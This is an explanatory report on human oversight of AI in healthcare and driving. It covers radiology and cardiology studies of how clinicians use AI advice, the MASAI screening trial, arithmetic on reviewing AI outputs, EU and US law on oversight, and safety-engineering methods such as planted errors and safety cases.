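*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied what professional radiologists could see. Showing them the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless they can correct these mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the data and also found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. People in its own experiment did the same.

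Radiologists can give a good AI too little weight on average and still follow some of its worst errors, so this finding is compatible with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Suppose a radiologist always averages their own estimate with the AI's, and reports disease if the result is above 50%. If the radiologist thinks the chance of disease is 20% and the AI correctly gives 70%, the result is 45% and the radiologist misses the disease. If the AI instead wrongly gives 90%, the result is 55% and the radiologist reports a disease that isn't there.

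Physicians have also gained little from a language model that outscored them. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little. Written cases give the model all the relevant facts, which a physician in a clinic has to find by questioning and examining the patient.

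In heart ultrasound, cardiologists assisted by AI missed severe cases that the AI had flagged. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five cardiologists to read 200 scans, 100 of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI flagged all 100. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of them without the AI and 83.8% with it, an increase that could be due to chance. The AI had made no errors on these 100 scans for the cardiologists to correct, so each severe case they missed with its help was a false override, a rate of about 16%.

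The AI also wrongly flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases, though all 18 had signs of heart damage, so a cardiologist might have wanted to look at them again anyway. Some of the researchers work for the AI's vendor, and the study deliberately included many cases of a type that is hard for people to diagnose. The AI cut the average reading time from 6.0 to 4.5 minutes.

Doctors may come to accept more of an AI's advice as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change, although each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month.

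A falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right, or that they had stopped checking. Mortality is too blunt a measure to show which. Radiologists also differed greatly in how often they rejected the AI's positive findings, which a department-wide average would hide. Some rejected half and others almost none. If 90 of every 100 such findings are right, a radiologist who rejects 50 must be wrong about at least 40.

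### MASAI: letting a risk score set the number of readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether a hospital could use AI to decide which scans need a second reader. Lång and colleagues describe the procedure for women in the AI group:

1. The software gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
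2. One radiologist reads scans with a score of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score. If it is 8 or more, they first read the scan unmarked and then look at the areas the software has marked as suspicious.
4. They call back women in the top 1% of risk for more tests, unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. If the software fails to produce a score, the scan gets the standard reading without AI.

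A safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group, gave these results for that half:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings, and 203 in the other group. Finding more cancers at screening is not enough if the method also overlooks dangerous ones, so the main test was the number of interval cancers. These tend to be more aggressive, and doctors diagnose them after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

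*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final trial results for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (82 and 93 cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

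Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. One concern is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is most likely with in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In the safety analysis, screening detected 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. However, sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers, so in situ cancers alone can't explain the gain. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

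MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI, and those with AI met the standard of doing no worse than unaided people. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also used one AI product, one type of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may start to rely on the AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use it, according to Lund University.

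### Why dividing the work can succeed

The reviewer who raised the error rate from 5% to 6.3% can lower it by checking fewer cases. Suppose the machine's 1,000 outputs include 100 that it marks as uncertain, with 30 errors among them, and 900 that it marks as confident, with 20 errors. The reviewer still catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 4% of correct outputs:

| | Errors before review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
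|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 uncertain outputs | 30 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 900 confident outputs | 20 | 10 | 35 | 45 |

Reviewing everything leaves 63 errors. Reviewing only the uncertain outputs leaves 38, with 18 among those outputs and 20 among the rest. Uncertain cases are probably harder for the reviewer too, but if the catch rate stayed the same, reviewing them would reduce errors as long as the false override rate was below about 21%.

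A reviewer with fewer cases also has more time for each, and may find more errors because they are more common among those cases. The MASAI trial was designed to use this effect. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew a scan's risk score to be quicker to suspect cancer when the score was high and slower when it was low, which would reduce missed cancers in the high-risk group and false alarms in the low-risk group. The overall results fit that expectation, but the trial did not test the effect separately from the risk marks and the second reader.

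Dividing the work in advance also means a person doesn't have to judge, case by case, whether a more accurate machine is wrong. The evidence that this improves results is promising but thin. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI beforehand, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

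Another arrangement keeps the human and machine judgements separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement was superior to ordinary double reading. It prevents the AI from influencing the first two readings, but it adds work, unlike the arrangement in MASAI, which reduces it.

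### The dispute over full automation

Checking every output can make a good system worse, even when the reviewers are competent and careful. People who want a human to check every decision can still point out that AI improved on unaided people in both meta-analyses. They can also argue that laboratory experiments understate what clinicians contribute. A bedside physician knows things that are missing from the AI's input, and contextual information did improve the radiologists' performance in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

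The case for letting AI act alone is strongest when it is measurably better than the available people. Each needless override then makes a patient's care worse, and requiring a specialist may leave patients with no service where specialists are scarce. Sánchez describes a system that detects eye damage without a specialist's check. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. Driverless taxis, which have fewer crashes than human drivers, also act alone.

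Breast screening data can be used to estimate how many cancers partial automation would miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used AI risk scores for a Norwegian sample, on the same ten-level scale as MASAI. If the AI had cleared every scan with a score of 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided reading 73% of the scans from women without cancer. They would also have missed 26 (2.7%) of the 949 cancers they had found at screening.

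The Swedish figures are similar. At 50 scans an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 600 hours reading the scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or about one per 100 hours. Whether to spend this time depends on what else the radiologists could do with it. They also knew that the AI had rated these scans as low-risk, so more careful reading might have found more cancers.

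The "measurably better" condition is hard to meet, though. Someone other than the vendor has to measure the system's performance on patients like those it will treat, as hospitals discovered after relying on Epic's figures for its first sepsis model. The result also has to hold after every software update.

A third position is to divide cases between people and AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. Giving people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. Checking facts online is far less risky than treating patients, so the experiment is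 evidence about how people use advice but doesn't prove that hospitals should divide cases this way.

These positions look different if the system suddenly breaks. Take the same 1,000 outputs and suppose a fault makes half of them wrong without changing how confident the machine is:

| Arrangement | Errors when working normally | Errors during the fault |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 500 |
| Person reviews everything | 63 | 270 |
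| Person reviews only the 100 uncertain outputs | 38 | 477 |

Reviewing every output slightly increases errors on ordinary days but greatly reduces them during a fault. It results in fewer total errors than the AI alone only if the system is faulty for more than about 20 days a year. To result in fewer errors than reviewing only uncertain outputs, the threshold is about 40 days. These figures assume that the reviewer catches half of the errors, both normally and during a fault. If months of uneventful checking lower the catch rate to 20%, the 20-day threshold rises to about 95 days.

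MASAI's arrangement gives more protection than the one in the last row because at least one radiologist reads every scan. If the software wrongly gave every scan a score of 1, women would lose the second reading, which a meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found detects 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The misleading scores would probably cause radiologists to miss some more cancers. But the staff would soon notice that no scans were arriving for double reading. A fault that gave the usual number of high scores, but to the wrong women, would be much harder to notice.

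The harm from a fault depends heavily on how long it lasts, and random checks of the confident outputs can shorten it. Suppose the reviewer also checks a random 100 of the 900 confident outputs. When the system works normally, the reviewer will change about five, four of them wrongly. During the fault, the reviewer will change about 27. A single sample would therefore give the hospital good reason to switch the system off, even if the reviewer misses half of the errors.

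## What laws and safety engineering require of human oversight

A hospital that finds a fault through random checks can stop it only if someone has the authority to switch the AI system off. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in most parts of the economy, will require someone to have this authority for many high-risk systems. It does not set a standard for how many errors that person must catch.

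### What an overseer must be able to do under EU law

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the duty. The provider, which is the company that puts a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Experiments and accidents show how hard each can be:

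| The overseer must be able to | Why this is hard |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | Only 6 of 48 participants mentioned that a failing murmur detector had become less reliable |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice contained errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | An alarm looks the same whether 69% or 16% of alarms are true |
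| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Cardiologists who could overrule an AI also overruled it when it was right |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact |

The AI Act names automation bias, and it is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. The Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, which is a weak remedy, and a regulator would struggle to prove that someone had not been aware of it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual.

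The provider designs the screen, but the hospital controls the conditions that make the bias worse, such as how many cases each physician reviews in an hour. Article 26, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't specify how much.

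Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The article has no similar rule for a scan that an AI system has wrongly cleared.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it sets no minimum accuracy. In practice, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a company should document the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and keep reports of tests under difficult conditions.

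*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that robustness includes coping with distribution shift. A system can also cause such a shift through a feedback loop, in which its outputs, such as sepsis alerts, change the data it later receives.

### Later dates and wide exceptions

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, gives two new dates:

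- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage of patients.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would assess them. The delay has a practical justification, since a duty to allow "effective" oversight is hard to enforce without a standard for testing it, but it also leaves patients without these protections for longer.

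Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A single sale before then exempts the whole model, so a company that sells one unit of a scan reader in July 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

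The amendment also narrows what the Act covers. Industrial machinery now falls under its own safety law, to which the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. For medical devices, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection. The duty to train staff is also weaker, since companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

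### Clinician review in US device law

US law uses human review in a different way. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, and so escapes device regulation, if it meets four conditions. The FDA explained how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the later version, sets out the conditions:

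1. The software does not analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, or makes recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

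In Europe, human oversight is an extra requirement for regulated products. In the United States, a product can fall outside device regulation if human review is possible. The murmur detector and the X-ray models would still be devices because they analyse signals and images, but a program that bases its advice on written notes might not be.

Small differences in what software does can determine whether the FDA enforces its device rules. The agency does not intend to enforce them against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnosis can also be exempt from enforcement, but not if it analyzes the scan itself.

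The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives only one recommendation. Such software fails the third condition, but the agency won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. This makes sense when the answer is obvious, but a doctor who sees a single suggestion has no alternatives to compare it with, and the software may be wrong that only one option is appropriate.

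The fourth condition depends on what the doctor can see and how long they have. The law firm Frier Levitt says the FDA recommends that companies disclose the software's intended use, the patients it suits, the inputs it needs, and a plain account of how they developed and validated it. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider whether the decision is urgent and how automated the software is. Considering urgency fits the evidence that people check less when they are short of time.

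But the condition concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible, so a company does not have to show that doctors catch wrong recommendations when they review them.

### Rules for drivers and driverless cars

Vehicle law sets different requirements depending on who is driving. With driver assistance, the person remains the driver and must watch the road. A United Nations regulation on driver control assistance, in force since 2024 in countries that apply it, requires carmakers to plan for inattention. The car must check that the driver is engaged and give stronger warnings if not.

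The United States does not use these UN regulations. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls when problems appear, as it did with Autopilot. This lets companies introduce new features quickly, but the regulator may not learn that a driver-monitoring system does not work until there have been crashes.

Some countries have defined new human roles for driverless cars. A 2021 German law requires a technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The car must be able to reach a safe state without the supervisor, so a slow reply causes delay but should not cause a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government has been bringing into force in stages, protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. An authorised company is responsible for the driving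 until the person has had time to take over.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, does not apply directly to cars, because vehicles have their own approval laws. It would be hard to apply strictly to cars anyway, since emergency braking happens too fast for a person to correct.

### Green and Elish on misplaced responsibility

All of these rules except the British one could leave a person responsible for errors they couldn't prevent. Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and made two main criticisms. First, the policies depend on people's ability to judge an algorithm's output well, and the evidence suggests that they usually can't. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and shifts the blame for its errors from the agency and the vendor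 to the front-line worker.

Workshops with academic experts illustrate the first criticism. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 test answers. Many participants tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline grades, or at the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly. The task resembles what an overseer with no clear instructions might face, although nobody's safety depended on the grades and the workshops did not measure how many errors people caught.

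In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them so little practice.

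The Tempe crash fits this pattern too. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver later faced a charge of negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. It was reasonable to hold her partly responsible, but no individual at Uber went to trial for the company's safety failings.

Green's evidence comes from government decisions such as bail and welfare. Oversight sometimes works better in medicine, where, for example, clinicians caught three in four wrong heart-rhythm labels. But his proposal does not depend on people always failing. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and to put both claims to public review.

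### What accuracy figures leave out

A defender of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Faas and colleagues give two ethical reasons for it: someone can be held to account, and human judgment stays part of decisions that affect people's lives. Suppose two hospitals use the same software to allocate places in a care programme, with the same error rate. At one, a patient who misses out can explain her circumstances to a nurse who has the power to change the decision, while at the other she only receives a score. The first hospital treats her better even if the nurse rarely changes anything, because she can contest the decision and get a reason for it.

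EU data protection law usually gives people a right to human intervention and to contest the result when a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly serious effects. A company can't necessarily avoid this rule by adding an employee who follows the score. Baum and Laux cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) studies oversight as a means to fairness, another aim that an overall accuracy figure does not capture.

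The reply is sound, but it supports only some kinds of human involvement. Contesting a decision requires somebody with time to hear appeals and reconsider the case, and accountability requires a named person or company with real control. Neither requires a radiologist to approve every scan, and an approval that takes a few seconds gives a patient no explanation or considered judgment. A dignified process can also lead to more deaths if the people in it make more errors than the machine. Where dignity and safety conflict, a hospital could let the machine handle routine cases and give patients a right of appeal.

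### A human check as one layer of protection

Safety engineers ask for much the same evidence as Green. In chemical plants, they assume that every safeguard sometimes fails and give each one a probability of failure. The method, called layer of protection analysis, estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying:

accident rate = rate of initial failures × P₁ × P₂ × …

where each *P* is the chance that a layer fails to stop a problem that has got through the layers before it.

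Suppose software suggests a dangerous drug dose in 100 of every 100,000 orders. Fixed limits in the prescribing system block 90 of these, leaving ten. If the physician misses half of those, five reach patients. But the doses that pass the limits are the ones that look plausible, so the physician may miss 80% of them, and then eight reach patients. If the hospital will accept only two, it needs a physician who misses no more than 20%, or another layer of checks.

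A check counts as a separate layer only if it is independent of the others. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed formulas for people who check each other's work. For someone who would miss a fraction *N* of errors when working alone, they gave the chance of missing an error after the first check has missed it:

| Dependence on the first check | Formula | If *N* = 10% |
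|---|---|---|
| None | N | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

These are rules of thumb based on expert judgment. They show how quickly a second check loses its value when the checker relies on the first. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish a person who forms a judgment separately from the machine from one who "thinks through" it, like a surgeon who sees the patient through a computer-generated overlay. Such a surgeon may do better work but can't serve as an independent check on the overlay.

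Engineers in process industries commonly assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten. People overseeing AI may fail more often than that. Participants missed 42% of the errors when the murmur detector was always wrong, and breast-screening readers missed a median of 61% of the cancers that their tool had missed. These figures come from small experiments with many errors, so they can't be applied directly to a hospital, but they give no reason to assume a 10% failure rate without testing it.

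Human oversight also can't close a very large gap between a system's error rate and the required rate. If each check missed one error in ten, eight fully independent checks would be needed to bring the National Academies' image classifier from a 3% error rate to one error in a billion. That helps explain why the committee looked for safety in the design of the whole system.

### Hazards without a malfunction

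Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that fail, such as a broken sensor or a loose wire. In the Tempe crash, the software worked as designed, including the delay before braking. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards of this kind, in which the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazards through simulation, track tests and road driving, and handle any they find the same way. Searching cannot prove that none are left, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

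ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver looking at a phone after 73 uneventful trips. A company therefore can't assume that drivers will pay attention merely because its rules require it. It has to estimate how often drivers look away and reduce the danger, for example with a camera that tracks their eyes.

### The parts of a monitored system

The first part of such a design is a defined operating domain, the conditions in which the system may run. For the murmur detector, these might be a patient over one year old, an approved stethoscope (one of two models), and background noise below a set level. Software can enforce all three by rejecting recordings that don't meet them. A limit that nobody can measure directly, such as "patients similar to those in the training data", is harder to enforce.

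The second is a check that runs alongside the learned model and does not share its weaknesses. Engineers often pair a complex program that does the task with a much simpler one that can only block the first. The fixed dose limits are an example, and an engineer can verify them line by line. Uber switched off a check of this kind when it disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

When either program detects a problem, the system needs a safe state to fall back on, such as a stop at the roadside or a return to stethoscopes. Article 14 requires the stop control to bring a system to a halt in such a state. The hospital also has to rehearse the fallback, because a clinic that has not used it for two years may have nobody who remembers how to run a full list of patients without the software.

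The hospital has to watch for drift and for errors concentrated in one group of patients, because no single physician sees enough cases to notice them. For software that looks for bleeding in the brain, Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologist on duty review the warnings, a senior radiologist audit past decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitor drift.

Privacy rules can make it hard to check results by race or other sensitive characteristics. A new Article 4a in the AI Act lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the storage period has ended. This protects patients' privacy, but a hospital that wants to repeat the check after a software update may have to collect the data again.

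### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A hospital rarely knows how many errors its reviewers miss, because unnoticed errors go unreported. It can find out by planting known errors. Airports do this with software that inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that they were fake. For the murmur detector, the hospital could take recordings from patients with confirmed murmurs and show them to reviewers as recordings the detector had cleared.

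Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and finds 12 real ones in the same batch. If real errors are equally hard to find, those 12 are about 80% of the total, so there were about 15 and the reviewer missed about three. If the planted errors are more obvious, as they easily can be, the reviewer missed more than that.

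Showing that a reviewer is very reliable takes a long time. If a reviewer misses 10% of errors, the chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 29. A reviewer therefore has to catch 29 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 10%. Showing a miss rate below 1% requires catching 299 in a row. With 50 cases a day and one planted error in every 100 cases, the first test takes about 12 working weeks and the second more than two years.

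Pooling several reviewers' results is faster, but the average can hide a reviewer who catches almost nothing. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert, so the measured detection rate may not hold after the planting stops. The result applies only to the kind of error the hospital planted. For example, planting invented drugs in a summary doesn't test whether physicians notice a missing allergy. The software must remove every planted error before it can affect a patient's care.

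### Reporting failures and withdrawing the system

A hospital may see a particular failure only once, but the manufacturer could see ten cases if every hospital reported it. Near misses are worth reporting too, since they are more common than injuries and reveal many of the same faults. Staff are less likely to report problems if they expect to be blamed, so a hospital that punishes physicians for accepting wrong results will probably hear about fewer wrong results. Companies face a similar temptation to withhold information, as Cruise's dealings with California's DMV showed.

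Someone must then be able to withdraw the system. Under Article 26, deployers who have reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The decision is easier if the hospital has set a limit in advance, for example nine errors in a random sample of 100 cleared cases. Without a preset limit, the decision is left to the people who bought the system and have organised their work around it. The Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained, but it might not have done so if the model had sent too few alerts.

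### Safety cases and tests of oversight

Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power often bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a general claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. For the murmur detector, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
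|---|---|---|
| The detector misses no more than 3% of murmurs here | A test on the clinic's own patients | A new stethoscope or a software update |
| Physicians catch at least half of the missed murmurs | Planted errors over three months | A heavier workload |
| Staff will notice a serious fault within a week | Weekly random samples and a simulated fault | Nobody has time to take the samples |
| The clinic can work without the detector | A rehearsal each quarter | Loss of listening skills |

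The last column matters because a safety case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an old aircraft with a long record was safe. A company that writes a safety case for its own AI system has an even stronger interest in concluding that the system is safe, so someone independent should try to refute the case.

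Research from 2026 defines successful oversight more clearly but offers few tested methods. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and provide a template for organisations to record who monitors what and how they can intervene. They distinguish three levels of increasing difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the system could alone. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

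The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues comes closest to a test that a hospital could copy, because it simulated a malfunction and counted the errors participants corrected. A clinic could run a similar session with its own physicians and 40 recordings before buying a detector. If its physicians did no better than those participants, the clinic would have to assume a 42% chance that their oversight fails and add other safeguards.
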